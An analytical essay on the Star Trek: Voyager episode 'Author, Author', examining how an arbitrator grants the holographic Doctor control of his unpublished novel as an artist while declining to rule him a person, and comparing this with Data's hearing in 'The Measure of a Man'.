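# Star Trek: Voyager's "Author, Author" and the legal standing of an artificial author

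## The episode: a hologram writes a novel and loses control of it

"Author, Author" is an episode from the seventh and last season of the American science-fiction series *Star Trek: Voyager*, first aired on 18 April 2001. Brannon Braga wrote the story, Phyllis Strong and Mike Sussman wrote the script, and David Livingston directed. A holographic doctor writes an interactive novel, a publisher releases an unfinished draft against his wishes, and the doctor has to find out whether he has any legal way to get it back. An arbitrator grants him control of the work as an "artist" but declines to rule that he is a person.

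The series follows a starship, *Voyager*, stranded on the far side of the galaxy. Its medical staff die in the first episode, and the crew switch on the Emergency Medical Hologram, or EMH, a computer program with a projected human body. Starfleet, which runs the ships of a union of planets called the Federation, designed the program for temporary use in emergencies. StarTrek.com's *The Best of The Doctor* recalls that it had to run full-time on *Voyager*. Over seven years it grew into a character with friends, ambitions and a passion for opera. The crew call him the Doctor. He is a Mark 1, the first EMH model. At first he could exist only in sickbay and a few other rooms with holographic projectors. In the third season he gained a mobile emitter, a small device on his arm that projects him wherever he goes, according to SlashFilm's *Star Trek* article on the character.

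One of those other rooms is the holodeck, which simulates places and people solid enough to touch. A holonovel is a story that someone plays there as one of the characters, dealing with the others face to face. The dispute also depends on the concept of a legal person, which is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a company. An entity can therefore be a legal person without thinking or feeling anything, although the characters in "Author, Author" tend to treat whether someone is a legal person and whether they can think or feel as the same question.

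### Where the story came from

The idea began with Robert Picardo, who plays the Doctor. He had sold Pocket Books a humorous book in the character's voice, and the magazine *Cinefantastique*, which Darren Mooney quotes in his review of the episode on the m0vie blog, traced Braga's story to that pitch. Picardo gives the same account in *WARP FIVE*, an interview feature on StarTrek.com. His friend Jeff Yagher, who was playing a rebel hologram in an earlier two-part story, "Flesh and Blood", kept asking him what holograms could and could not do, and told him he should write a book. Braga heard that Picardo was writing one, and wrote an episode in which the Doctor does too. The dates fit this account, since TrekToday reported in January 2001 that Picardo and Yagher were working on *The Hologram's Handbook*, and Writers Write's *Star Trek Voyager* page lists it as an 82-page paperback from April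 2002.

The *Handbook* is a spoof of self-help books, with advice for a brilliant hologram who has to put up with slower "organics". The episode added the theme of rights. *'Author, Author' A-Plot* (Amy, 2001) reported two months before broadcast that Picardo had told the magazine *Cinescape*, "It's about holographic rights." In the official summary, reprinted that same month in *'Author, Author' Synopsis & Cast Info* (Christian, 2001), the novel's hologram lives "in virtual slavery". Sussman, quoted on the fan site TrekCore, called the Doctor's work a roman à clef, a novel about real people under invented names. For Sussman, the most important part of the script was the Doctor's wish to be seen as "a legitimate writer and a regular person", and the arbitrator later grants him roughly the first status but not the second.

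### Inside *Photons Be Free*

A new link with Earth allows *Voyager* eleven minutes of live conversation a day, enough for three people, and the crew draw numbered chips for their turns. According to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*, the Doctor draws number one and calls Ardon Broht of the publishing house Broht & Forrester. He has already sent Broht a draft, which Broht wants to distribute at once, but the Doctor asks for time to revise. He then brags about the conversation to Tom Paris, the ship's pilot and an occasional holonovelist, who talks him into a preview.

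The novel is titled *Photons Be Free*. Its introduction lasts nine minutes, a length DeCandido (2021) calls "horse-choking" in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*. The player then becomes the EMH of the starship *Vortex*, a gloomier copy of *Voyager* that is always on red alert, according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha. The program puts every player in a medical uniform, and the crew treats every player the same, whether a Klingon woman or a human man.

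The crew mistreat the hologram from the first chapter. Two casualties arrive in sickbay, one dying of a ruptured aorta and the other, Lieutenant Marseilles, with a mild concussion. The player should treat the dying man first, but Captain Jenkins shoots him so that Marseilles will be seen instead. In a later chapter, Marseilles invents an emergency in engineering to get the hologram out of sickbay while he entertains a woman on one of the beds, and threatens to erase the hologram's memory if he tells Marseilles's wife. Jenkins then audits the hologram's program, finds that some of its memory is used for music and daydreams, and orders her officers to remove them. His one ally, Three of Eight, helps him try to escape, but a force field stops him. In the last chapter, Three of Eight pleads for his rights. "He's a piece of technology," Jenkins replies. "He has no rights." She has the program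 taken apart and restarted, and the scene fades to black.

To leave sickbay, the player must wear the *Vortex* version of the mobile emitter, a fifty-kilogram backpack. B'Elanna Torres, *Voyager*'s chief engineer and Paris's wife, complains that it was like carrying a small shuttlecraft. The Doctor explains, in dialogue that Mooney quotes, that the pack is a metaphor for "the burdens that I live with every day", a constant reminder of being different from everyone else, and that he wanted the player to feel the weight literally. Captain Janeway fairly objects that the real emitter liberated him by letting him move freely around the ship.

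The novel persuades by putting the player in the hologram's position. The player takes orders and insults but is never given a thesis about holograms to accept or reject. This is a very effective way to win sympathy, but it is flawed as an argument because the player who staggers under the pack can already feel pain and hurt pride. The player learns how such treatment would feel to a being with feelings, but not whether a hologram is such a being, which the arbitrator later admits he does not know.

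The Doctor says he wrote the novel to draw attention to the other Mark 1 holograms, whom he calls his brothers. In the earlier episode "Life Line" he discovered that Starfleet had rejected the Mark 1 and, as the *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2021) entry on that episode recounts, set the other copies to scrubbing plasma conduits on waste barges. DeCandido finds the premise of medical holograms in menial jobs idiotic, but within the story it gives the Doctor a real grievance. Oddly, the novel has little to do with that grievance. He set it on a starship, with a physician as the hero and his own shipmates as the villains. He defends this by saying, "I write what I know." Jammer's Reviews, a fan site that gave the episode top marks in 2001, points out that an audience will naturally take this to mean he has experienced the oppression himself.

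### The crew object

Paris is appalled, and his colleagues play the novel and recognize themselves in it. The *Vortex* crew includes a hypochondriac Ensign Kymble for Harry Kim, a vicious engineer named Torrey for Torres, and a Captain Jenkins who is Janeway with darker hair and a wall of antique guns. Kim asks what their families will think. Janeway plays the last chapter and summons the Doctor, who insists that the characters are larger than life and nothing like the crew. He tells her that, unlike Jenkins, she hasn't executed any of his patients, as far as he knows.

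The Doctor's position is weaker than he admits. Both DeCandido and Mooney bring up "Tuvix", an episode in which an accident fuses two crewmen into a single new man, and Janeway has him split apart, ending his life, after the Doctor refuses to do it. Mooney adds "Latent Image", in which the Doctor has time to save only one of two patients, saves his friend, and nearly breaks down from guilt, so Janeway deletes his memories of the event. The sickbay shooting looks like a lurid combination of the two episodes. The Doctor invented the gun and the motive, but Janeway really did overrule her physician on a matter of life and death.

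Paris retaliates by rewriting the Doctor's program. When the Doctor next opens it, he is cast as a junior assistant aboard the starship *Voyeur*. The chief medical officer has a comb-over, worries about missing his tee time, and gives a Klingon aphrodisiac to a patient resembling the Doctor's colleague Seven of Nine so that he can seduce her. Paris has also disabled the exit, so the Doctor has to sit through it. When the Doctor storms off to protest, Paris, who has kept the original safe, repeats the Doctor's own defence, telling him not to be ridiculous because the character isn't him.

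Paris makes a sound point with his parody. If the disclaimer "this is fiction" protects the Doctor's portrait of Paris, it also protects Paris's portrait of the Doctor, and the Doctor plainly does not think it does. But the parody does not address the treatment of holograms, and it does not cover Paris's whole complaint. He is hurt most by the thought that his friend still sees him as the self-indulgent womaniser he was years ago.

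Neelix, the ship's cook, takes a gentler approach. He is the only one to say he enjoyed the novel, and he persuades the Doctor that he can disguise the characters and keep the message. The rewrite will take weeks, but Broht expects a final draft the next day, so Neelix gives the Doctor his turn on the link to ask for a delay. The crew thank the Doctor for considering their feelings. He asks Paris to help with the revisions, and Paris agrees.

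### Protest or apology?

Critics disagree about what the Doctor is doing by writing the novel. David Greven discusses it in *Gender and Sexuality in Star Trek*, where, according to Memory Alpha, he argues that the franchise speaks to queer audiences through allegory. In the passage Mooney quotes, Greven says the Doctor portrays the crew as cruel and depraved, the reverse of the tolerant people they believe themselves to be, and makes them see that portrayal through his eyes. Greven takes the harshness that puts viewers off as evidence of a "now fully developed radicalisation", in which the Doctor, an outsider to a conformist society, no longer seeks its acceptance.

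Mooney grants part of this. He points out that the Doctor's introduction calls the crew "organics", a word that only the show's militant holograms had used before. But he objects that the episode backs away from the Doctor's anger almost as soon as the Doctor voices it. Janeway remarks that she'd think the story "was written by someone who feels oppressed", and asks whether he sees himself that way. "Of course not," he says. He could have cited much of what the crew had done to him, but the writers have him mention none of it. Over the following scenes they bring him round to an apology, and the crew offer very little in return.

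Greven and Mooney are partly reading different works, since Greven describes the novel and Mooney the episode around it. A character can write an angry book and then lose his nerve. The evidence about the Doctor's own state of mind is mixed. Jammer's Reviews accepts his denial, but he may not be candid with a commanding officer who has edited his memory before, and the line about burdens he lives with every day sounds as if he does feel oppressed. "Fully developed" still goes too far, because a radical who no longer cared about the crew's good opinion would not have agreed to a rewrite to keep it. Mooney gives the better account of the episode, though Greven better explains why the novel stings.

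### Broht refuses

The crew then learns over the link with Earth that Broht has released the draft, and that *Photons Be Free* is already playing in thousands of holosuites, the commercial version of the holodeck. The Doctor demands a recall and a public apology, but Broht refuses. When Janeway says that authors have rights, Broht answers that "according to Federation law, holograms have no rights", which is close to what Captain Jenkins says in the novel. The Doctor complains that he has "no more legal standing than a replicator", the machine that makes the crew's meals.

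The Doctor had been eager to publish, but he wants the draft back because he says it puts the crew's reputations at risk. Retellings can easily lose this motive by reducing the episode to a simple story of an artificial author robbed of his work. Nobody mentions royalties, and Jammer's Reviews could not see what Broht stood to gain by taking a hard line in a society that has supposedly given up the profit motive. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* article judges the Doctor's eventual win pyrrhic if the goal was to keep an embarrassing novel away from the public.

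The crew first discuss remedies that would protect them without addressing the Doctor's legal status. Tuvok, the security chief, suggests claiming that the novel reveals classified information, so that Starfleet could ask for a recall. Paris replies that a cover-up would convince everyone the story was true. Chakotay, the first officer, proposes a defamation claim. Paris says they would then have to prove that the story is about them and has harmed them, when they hope nobody will believe it is about them. That leaves the Doctor's own claim to the work, and Janeway asks for a hearing before a Federation arbitrator.

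## The hearing: why the Doctor is ruled an artist but not a person

The crew consider four ways of getting the novel back. They choose the only one that requires showing that the Doctor is a person, and it succeeds only in part, because the arbitrator rules that he is an artist but not a person.

### Choosing a case

The main reason to drop the claim that the novel reveals classified information is the one Paris has already given, that a cover-up would look like a confession. The claim would also leave the decision to Starfleet, which would have to request the recall. Defamation would at least be the crew's own complaint, but they would have to bring it against the Doctor, who wrote the insulting portraits. Winning would establish that their friend had libelled them.

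Tuvok then offers a cleverer argument, in dialogue that Mooney quotes. If the Doctor has no right to control his work, he never had the right to make an agreement about it, and the crew could argue that "the original contract is invalid". Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Broht says that holograms have no rights, so the Doctor has no right to control *Photons Be Free*.
2. Nobody can give permission to publish a work that he has no right to control.
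3. Broht's only permission came from the Doctor.
4. Broht therefore has no permission to publish.

Tuvok's argument is attractive because it takes its first premise from Broht. Broht treats the Doctor as an author when he receives the manuscript but as an appliance when the Doctor asks for it back, and Tuvok would make him choose. In *Author, Author*, a review on the Treknobabble blog, Matthew and Kevin (2021) mostly agree about this point. Kevin calls the hearing a "gaping logic hole" because a being who cannot decide what happens to his work cannot sell it either, so Broht loses however the judge rules. Matthew replies that Tuvok does think of this, but he agrees that the Doctor's side should have raised it at the hearing.

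Kevin concludes too quickly, because a missing permission matters only if publishing the novel requires one, and none of the four steps establishes that it does. If nobody owns the novel, perhaps anybody may publish it, just as anybody may print a play whose copyright has expired. Broht would lose any exclusive claim, and his rivals could publish their own editions, but he would not have to recall any copies. This is close to his actual position, since he thinks a hologram's lack of rights leaves him free to do as he likes. He might have to return whatever he received under a void contract, but if his view of holograms is right, nobody is entitled to it.

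The novel may instead belong to someone else. A reader commenting on Mooney's review suggests that Lewis Zimmerman, who created the EMH program, and Starfleet, which operates it, both have an interest in the novel. If either of them owns it, Tuvok's argument works against Broht, who published it without the owner's permission. But the owner could then approve the publication afterward or withhold the novel permanently. If Starfleet were the owner, it would own the Doctor's protest against its own decision to make the other Mark 1s scrub conduits. Tuvok could use this argument to take the book away from Broht, but not to give it to the Doctor.

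Paris objects for a different reason, telling Tuvok, "you want to concede that the Doctor isn't a person." This is logically unfair, because Tuvok only says what would follow *if* the Doctor had no rights. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and Tuvok could have told the arbitrator that the Doctor is a person and that, even if he is not, the contract is void. But Paris is right to object to winning on the second ground, because the crew would have obtained a decision that a hologram cannot make a contract, and that decision would also have applied to the other Mark 1s.

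Mooney has some sympathy for Tuvok's plan. He compares it with Steven Spielberg's film *Lincoln*, in which the president accepts questionable legal and moral positions to get slavery abolished, and he thinks the crew haven't earned their high-mindedness, given how they have treated the Doctor. But Tuvok's plan would only have gotten one holonovel withdrawn, a much smaller goal than abolition, so the comparison supports him less than Mooney suggests.

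Janeway sides with Paris. She wants to prove that the Doctor is "just as much a person as any of us" by telling his real life story. She has already promised him that he has the same rights as everyone else in the crew, a line Lauren Busser quotes in *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright* (2020). Proving that he is a person is far more than she needs to do to get the book recalled.

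### The evidence

The arbitrator hears the case over several days through the link with Earth. Tuvok acts as the Doctor's advocate, a job he had done once before, in "Death Wish". Broht argues that the Doctor is merely a program and compares him to a replicator. Tuvok answers that he has never encountered a replicator that could "compose music, or paint landscapes, or perform microsurgery", as Busser quotes him.

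Tuvok's answer is good, but it addresses a narrower question than whether the Doctor is a person, which is what Janeway wants settled. A replicator makes copies from stored patterns and doesn't originate anything. The Doctor's music and landscapes show that he does originate things, as an author does. His microsurgery shows only that he is versatile, and a machine could be very versatile without being a person. Tuvok has made a case that the Doctor is an artist, and the arbitrator will accept roughly that much.

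DeCandido lists the earlier episodes that Janeway, Kim, Seven and Reginald Barclay, an engineer on Earth, bring up in their testimony. According to TrekCore's synopsis, the witnesses hope to demonstrate the Doctor's creativity, ambition, friendship and fallibility.

The evidence of the Doctor's ambition is his wish to become the Emergency Command Hologram. He daydreams about commanding the ship in "Tinker, Tenor, Doctor, Spy" and later does so in "Workforce". Starfleet designed him to treat patients in an emergency, so the wish to command looks like his own. The evidence of friendship is that he gave Seven lessons in social life and, in "Life Line", went to treat Zimmerman, who was ill. Seven grew up in the Borg, a collective of cyborgs with no individual lives. Her lessons are useful evidence because they went on for years and had little to do with medicine, though a sceptic could call them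 an extension of a physician's concern for his patient.

Janeway's testimony is the most surprising because she cites the Doctor's misconduct in his favour. In "Flesh and Blood", he joined a group of rebel holograms that hunters called the Hirogen had been using as prey. Janeway tells the arbitrator that he disobeyed her direct orders and endangered the ship and crew. In the exchange on TrekCore, the arbitrator remarks that this was hardly commendable, and she replies, "No, it wasn't. But it was Human."

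Janeway means that disobedience of this kind shows a will. She cannot mean the word literally, since nobody in the hearing doubts that Tuvok, a Vulcan, and Broht, a Bolian, are persons. Disobedience alone proves nothing, because a faulty machine also ignores commands. But the Doctor disobeyed out of sympathy for the other holograms, which is better evidence of a mind of his own than an aria he might have sung on request. Janeway adds that he has become her friend and is "as real as any flesh and blood I have ever known".

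All of this testimony is about what the Doctor has done. Broht can accept it and still maintain that a sufficiently elaborate program would do the same things without being conscious, and the witnesses have no reply to that. They are certain because they have lived with the Doctor for seven years, and the arbitrator has not.

### The ruling

In the decision, as reproduced by TrekCore, the arbitrator accepts that the Doctor exhibits many of the traits associated with a person, including intelligence, creativity, ambition and "even fallibility". He then asks whether these traits are real or whether the Doctor is "merely programmed to simulate them", and answers, "To be honest, I don't know." He expects that someone will have to decide eventually, because the issue of holographic rights is not going away, but for now he is "not prepared to rule" that the Doctor is legally a person. But because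 the Doctor is obviously no ordinary hologram, he is willing to "extend the legal definition of artist to include The Doctor". He therefore rules that the Doctor "has the right to control his work" and orders the immediate recall of all copies.

The arbitrator declines to decide whether the Doctor is a person. Plagiarism Today reports his answer as a "no", although it adds that he may only have been uncomfortable saying yes on the evidence he had. A ruling that the Doctor is not a person would count against the next hologram who comes to court, while a refusal to decide leaves the question open to be argued again with better evidence. The decision also contains nothing about a contract, although TrekCore's page on the guest characters has the arbitrator ruling that Broht breached one. He could hardly have found a breach without first deciding that a hologram can make a contract.

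The arbitrator's doubt about simulation also helps explain why he goes further on authorship than on personhood. Simulated pain may not be pain, and the Doctor's behavior cannot settle whether he feels it. Simulated authorship is much harder to tell apart from real authorship, because even if the Doctor only simulates creativity, he has still produced several new chapters that a publisher was eager to sell. Someone could object that a text is art only if its maker meant something by it, which would bring back the doubt about the Doctor's inner life. The arbitrator does not discuss this objection and seems to assume that the novel is enough to show that the Doctor is a novelist.

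### A person who creates

The arbitrator's solution is odd given the wording of the law. DeCandido reports that the Twelfth Guarantee, a provision of Federation law, defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work. DeCandido explains the outcome by saying that the Doctor has created such a work and so should have an artist's rights, but this overlooks the requirement that an artist be a person. Under that definition, the arbitrator cannot find that the Doctor is an artist while declining to find that he is a person.

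The arbitrator might be using a legal fiction, which is a statement that a court treats as true for a limited purpose whether or not it is. Courts have long treated companies as persons in this way so that they can own property and be sued. On this reading, the definition stays as it is, and the Doctor counts as a person only when the subject is his novel. This fits the result of the ruling well but not its language, because the arbitrator says twice that he cannot call the Doctor a person and never says that he will deem him one.

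Alternatively, he has changed the definition, so that "artist" now covers at least one creator who may not be a person. This is the most natural reading of "extend the legal definition", and it removes the contradiction because the old wording no longer governs the case. But it is unclear where the new definition stops. Plagiarism Today asks whether a monkey that photographs itself would now own the picture, and what would happen to elephants and pigs that paint. The Federation's own holodecks present a harder case, since they are full of characters who could presumably produce a sketch if a player asked for one.

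A lawyer might answer that the arbitrator has decided only the dispute before him. He extends the definition of an artist to include the Doctor, by name, and says nothing about holograms in general. Judges often prefer to rule on the narrowest ground that will settle a case, and this case was about a book. Mooney, less charitably, calls the decision a "cynical punt", the same evasion that ended the android Data's hearing twelve years earlier.

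Reading the ruling as narrow explains its scope but not how the Doctor can count as an artist when the definition says "a person", so this reading has to be combined with one of the others. The one that fits best is that the arbitrator changed the definition for the Doctor alone. That is defensible as a stopgap but poor law, because his only reason for the exception is that the Doctor is "no ordinary hologram", and he sets no standard for deciding whether another hologram would qualify.

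### Whether an artist can own anything

Plagiarism Today makes the more basic objection that the arbitrator answered the wrong question. Being an artist means the Doctor can create a work, but the dispute was over whether he can hold the legal right to it, and the law in the episode appears to reserve that right for persons. The maker of a work doesn't always own it. For example, an employee may write a manual that belongs to the company.

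The arbitrator gives the Doctor a right but declines to call him a person. That comes close to a contradiction under the usual definition of a legal person as anything that can hold rights or duties. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki rejects that definition and treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements, among them owning property, making contracts, going to court, having one's life and liberty protected, and not being anyone's property. A small child has some of these and an adult has more. Something could have one or two without having enough to be a legal person, and the Doctor after the ruling would be an example.

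This answers the charge of incoherence, but not the whole objection. Kurki's theory allows a legal system to grant rights one at a time, but Federation law may not allow an arbitrator to do so. If the law does confine this right to persons, the arbitrator needed some authority to make an exception. Plagiarism Today concedes that the law may have changed after humans met other intelligent species, but reasonably suspects that replacing "human" with "person" was that change.

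It also considers what kind of right this could be in an economy without money. It suggests something like moral rights, which protect an author's connection with a work rather than his income, but then objects that control over distribution is a commercial right. In some countries, such control is also partly a moral right. French law lets an author decide when a work is first made public, and even withdraw it later if he compensates the publisher. The Doctor's grievance is of this kind, because he never asked for royalties and wanted an unfinished draft back. But French law also describes moral rights as attached to the author's person. If that is the model, the arbitrator has given the Doctor one of the most personal rights an author can have while declining to say that he is a person.

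The table applies the distinction to four things the Doctor might want to do. "Shown" marks an answer the episode gives, and "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from it.

| Can he... | A person | An artist only | A mere object |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall the novel? | Yes (shown) | Yes (shown) | No (inferred) |
| sign a publishing contract? | Yes (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | No (inferred) |
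| refuse reassignment? | Yes, if he can resign (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | No (shown) |
| refuse deletion? | Yes (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | No (inferred) |

The arbitrator decides only the middle cell of the top row. The cell to its left counts as shown because Broht never disputes that ordinary authors have rights, and objects only that this author is a hologram. As for contracts, the crew encourage the Doctor to find another publisher, which would be strange advice if he could not contract with one. A right to control his work would also be much less useful to him if he could not license it.

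The last scene takes place four months after the ruling, and TrekCore's synopsis describes hundreds of Mark 1s on an asteroid mining dilithium, a mineral used in starship engines. Nobody has asked them whether they want to. The Doctor's new status gives him no obvious defence against joining them, because it concerns his work as a novelist and not as a physician. It also wouldn't clearly protect his program. Janeway had his memories removed without his consent in "Latent Image", and nothing in the arbitrator's decision would prevent a captain from doing it again. Starfleet could conceivably delete him and leave his rights in the novel intact.

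### A hollow victory

The arbitrator orders the recall but not the public apology the Doctor also wanted. "I don't mean to sound ungrateful," the Doctor says, "but it feels like a hollow victory. Pardon the pun." The pun is on his body, a projection with nothing inside. He is disappointed mainly because thousands of people have already played the draft, and he apologises to Janeway for the damage.

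A recall can retrieve copies, but players will still remember Captain Jenkins shooting a patient. Plagiarism Today notes that a work can be released only once, and that trying to suppress it afterwards may draw more attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Paris's worry about a cover-up also applies, since a suspicious public might take any recall as a confession. The hearing did at least let Janeway and the others describe their life with the Doctor in their own words, which a quiet request from Starfleet would not have done.

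The Doctor still intends to finish the revision and take it to another publisher. In the closing scene on the asteroid, one Mark 1 recommends *Photons Be Free* to another and calls it "quite provocative". The episode does not make clear whether the first Mark 1 has played the new version or a copy of the old one that Broht never got back.

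## Comparison with Data's hearing in "The Measure of a Man"

"The Measure of a Man", a *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode that first aired twelve years earlier, on 13 February 1989, gave *Voyager*'s writers a model for the Doctor's hearing. Melinda Snodgrass, a former attorney, wrote it. In the episode, a Starfleet legal officer must decide whether Data, an android, can stop a scientist from taking him apart. Data is a lieutenant commander on the starship *Enterprise* under Captain Jean-Luc Picard.

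### The case against Data

Bruce Maddox, a Starfleet scientist, wants to dismantle Data to learn how his brain works and build more androids like him. He promises to reassemble Data with his memories intact. Data doubts that Maddox can do it, and fears that even if the facts survived, the quality of his experiences might not. Picard at first sees some value in the experiment. In DeCandido's recap, Data responds by asking why Starfleet doesn't make all its officers replace their eyes with visors like the one worn by the blind engineer Geordi La Forge, which lets him see better than other humans. The obvious answer is that an officer's eyes are his own, and the dispute is over whether the same is true of Data's brain.

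Starfleet orders Data to join Maddox. Data resigns, and Maddox replies that property cannot resign. Captain Phillipa Louvois, who runs the legal office on a new starbase, agrees with Maddox. According to TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, she relies on a precedent from the twenty-first century. Picard demands a hearing. Louvois has no staff, so she requires Picard to defend Data and his first officer, William Riker, to argue for Maddox. She will rule against Data at once if Riker holds back.

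Riker has Data bend a steel bar, removes his forearm and finally switches him off. "Pinocchio is broken," he says, in the wording on TrekCore's *Episode Quotes* page. The scene is terrific theatre, but the argument is thin because it proves only that Data is a machine, which Picard readily admits. Being switched off doesn't set Data apart from humans either, since an anaesthetist can make a person unconscious. Riker's better argument is that a man built Data to serve human needs and wrote the program that dictates his responses. Broht later says much the same about the Doctor.

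During a recess, Picard talks to Guinan, who runs the ship's bar. She reminds him that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work, and that Maddox could give Starfleet an army of them. Picard realises that she is describing slavery, and that no one has noticed because they have been using the word "property".

Back in the hearing, Picard asks Data about the things he packed when he thought he was leaving. They include his medals and a hologram of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate with whom he was once intimate. Then Picard calls Maddox and asks him to define sentience. Maddox names three criteria, and Picard takes them in turn:

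1. **Intelligence.** Maddox concedes this, because Data can learn, understand and cope with new situations.
2. **Self-awareness.** Picard asks Data what he is doing. Data says that he is taking part in a hearing about whether he is a person or property, and that his life may depend on it.
3. **Consciousness.** Picard doesn't try to prove this. He asks what follows if Data has even the smallest degree of it, and nobody present can suggest a way to measure it.

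The second step is weaker than Picard suggests. Data's answer shows that he can describe his situation accurately, but a sceptic could say that a program might do that without experiencing anything. On consciousness, Picard challenges Maddox to prove that Picard himself is sentient. Maddox finds this absurd, with some reason, because he knows from his own case what a human brain can do and has no similar basis for judging Data. But he wants to do something irreversible, so his ignorance should worry him more than it does.

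Maddox also says he hopes to build hundreds of Datas. Picard replies that they would be a race and asks Louvois whether she is prepared to condemn Data "and all who come after him" to slavery.

Louvois rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property. She doesn't know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one, and she thinks he should be free to explore that question himself. Her ruling gives him "the freedom to choose", and he refuses to let Maddox dismantle him. In his StarTrek.com essay *The Legal Standing Of "New Life"*, Ben Jones correctly observes that she leaves Data's personhood open. Jones adds that Data's sentience is not in doubt, but Louvois never says so, and the hearing did not establish that Data met Maddox's third criterion for sentience, consciousness.

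### Two adjudicators who don't know

| | Data, 1989 | The Doctor, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| At stake | His body, perhaps his life | Control of an unfinished novel |
| Opponent | A scientist with Starfleet's orders behind him | A private publisher |
| Question put | Is he Starfleet's property? | Is he a person, with an author's rights? |
| Main evidence | Three criteria of sentience, and his keepsakes | His life on *Voyager*, as his friends tell it |
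| Ruling | He is not property and may choose | He counts as an artist and may control his work |
| Left open | Whether he is conscious or has a soul | Whether he is a person |

A reader commenting on Jammer's Reviews points out that Maddox threatens to violate Data's body, while the Doctor is caught up in a civil tort, a private legal wrong that people usually settle with money.

Both adjudicators have to decide without knowing what they are dealing with, so the consequences of a mistake affect how they can rule. If Louvois wrongly frees a machine, Maddox loses an experiment, but if she wrongly hands over a person, Starfleet may kill him. She can therefore give Data the benefit of the doubt without a theory of consciousness. The arbitrator is under much less pressure. If he gets the novel wrong, either Broht withdraws some copies needlessly or the Doctor stays embarrassed, so he can grant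 a small right and wait. The other Mark 1s have the urgent case, but nobody has brought it to him.

Mooney's charge that the arbitrator avoids the question as Louvois did is only half right. Both grant a specific freedom to a being they cannot classify, but Louvois answers the legal question before her by rejecting Maddox's claim, which depended on Data being property. She doesn't decide whether Data has a soul, but she didn't need to. The arbitrator, however, declines to decide the question Janeway had put to him. Louvois also grants far more freedom. Her ruling lets Data refuse the procedure and, presumably, leave Starfleet for good, whereas the arbitrator's lets the Doctor recall a book.

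Mooney is more convincing when he compares how the two episodes present the debate. Snodgrass spends a whole episode on Data's rights and gives the best speech against them to Riker, who doesn't believe it. *Voyager* fits the hearing into roughly the last ten minutes, and Broht argues little beyond comparing the Doctor to a replicator. Picard also has to face his own early willingness to let the experiment go ahead, while Janeway never has to face what she did to the Doctor's memory.

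### Should Tuvok have cited Data?

DeCandido finds it "especially idiotic" that nobody on *Voyager* mentions Data's case. He says that legal proceedings are all about precedent and that this case had established Data's sentience. He is right that the silence is strange, since Tuvok is a careful advocate and Data was a decorated officer whose case was only twelve years old. But citing the case would have helped the Doctor less than DeCandido thinks.

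Louvois established that nobody owns Data, but something can be unowned without being a person, such as a wild deer, which usually belongs to nobody. A company is a legal person even though its shareholders own it. Freedom from ownership is only one element in Kurki's bundle. Tuvok could have used Data's case to show that an artificial being can have that element, but he would still have had to argue for the rest.

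Data's case is a poor precedent for what Janeway wanted, but a rather good one for what the arbitrator did. Louvois protected a machine's freedom while admitting that she didn't know what he was, and the arbitrator could have cited her when he protected a hologram's rights to his novel without deciding what the hologram was. Tuvok could also have used the case against any claim that programmed beings can never have rights. Broht would have answered that his point was about holograms, and that Data isn't one.

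Louvois was a Starfleet officer deciding a dispute within Starfleet, so under most real legal systems, a civilian arbitrator hearing a publishing case could find her reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it. Louvois herself started from a precedent but eventually ruled the other way.

Broht's best reply would have been that Data had a commission. As Jones points out, Starfleet did not build Data. Its officers found him, and he joined by choice. A committee admitted him to Starfleet Academy, with Maddox casting the only vote against. The Doctor never applied to join. A Starfleet engineer designed him, and Starfleet installed him in sickbay with the rest of the equipment, so its claim to own him looks stronger than its claim to own Data.

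The commission is good evidence of how Starfleet had treated Data. Starfleet ordered him to report to Maddox, as it would any officer, whereas Louvois compares him to a toaster before the hearing. But a commission can hardly be the source of his rights, since civilians have rights without one. Picard's main argument doesn't depend on it either. He says that all beings are in some sense created, and that this doesn't make them their creators' property. If that is true of Data, it is also true of the Doctor, even though Starfleet paid for his development.

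Broht could also have pointed out that there are hundreds of Mark 1s and only one Data. The Doctor's creator, Zimmerman, thought of him as replaceable. According to DeCandido's *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* entry on "Life Line", Zimmerman refuses to repair the Doctor and offers to send a Mark 4 when the others say that *Voyager* needs him. They decline because they want the Doctor himself.

The existence of other Mark 1s is a bad reason to deny that the Doctor is a person. Identical twins are two people, and after seven years on *Voyager* he is no longer much like them. In the 1989 episode, Picard treated large numbers as a reason for more care, because a mistake about Data would be repeated with every copy. Still, the number of Mark 1s helps explain why an arbitrator might be nervous, since finding that the Doctor is a person could have deprived Starfleet of a workforce, whereas freeing Data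 deprived it of only one research subject.

DeCandido grants that most holograms aren't sentient and asks for some legal standing for those that are. His examples include Moriarty, a holodeck villain who becomes aware of what he is, and Vic Fontaine, a holographic lounge singer. His position is sensible, but it requires a test for telling sentient holograms from the rest. Maddox's criteria are the only test proposed in either hearing, and nobody knows how to apply the third, consciousness.

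### The miners

In the closing scene of "Author, Author", set four months after the Doctor wins the right to control his novel, Mark 1s mine dilithium with pickaxes. One recommends *Photons Be Free* to another and tells him to ask the operator to run "Program Forty-Seven Beta". The Doctor's "brothers" apparently need an operator's help to play his novel.

Mooney argues that Picard's fear in the 1989 episode has come true. Picard fought the prospect of "every ship in Starfleet with a Data on board", doing dangerous work as a disposable servant. The Federation now uses holograms this way in a mine, and Mooney concludes that it "has effectively embraced slavery". He adds that earlier *Star Trek* stories treat dilithium mining as work for convicts and slaves. He also argues that the series has shown holograms becoming self-aware if left running long enough, which would make it monstrous to keep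 these miners running.

Jamahl Epsicokhan, who writes Jammer's Reviews, sees the same scene as hopeful. He calls the hearing a first step for hologram rights and finds it realistic that the arbitrator goes no further based on a single case. He thinks the miners may be becoming aware of their own potential. He takes assurance from the scene's light touch that the issue will progress, even if viewers never see it.

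DeCandido, who also objects to giving medical programs such jobs, asks why anyone in the twenty-fourth century would dig with pickaxes. This complaint about the setting is unanswerable, and it slightly weakens Mooney's parallel, because Maddox at least wanted his androids for work they would have done well. But it also makes the Federation look worse, because if ordinary machinery could mine the dilithium, nobody can claim that it was necessary to use workers who might be persons.

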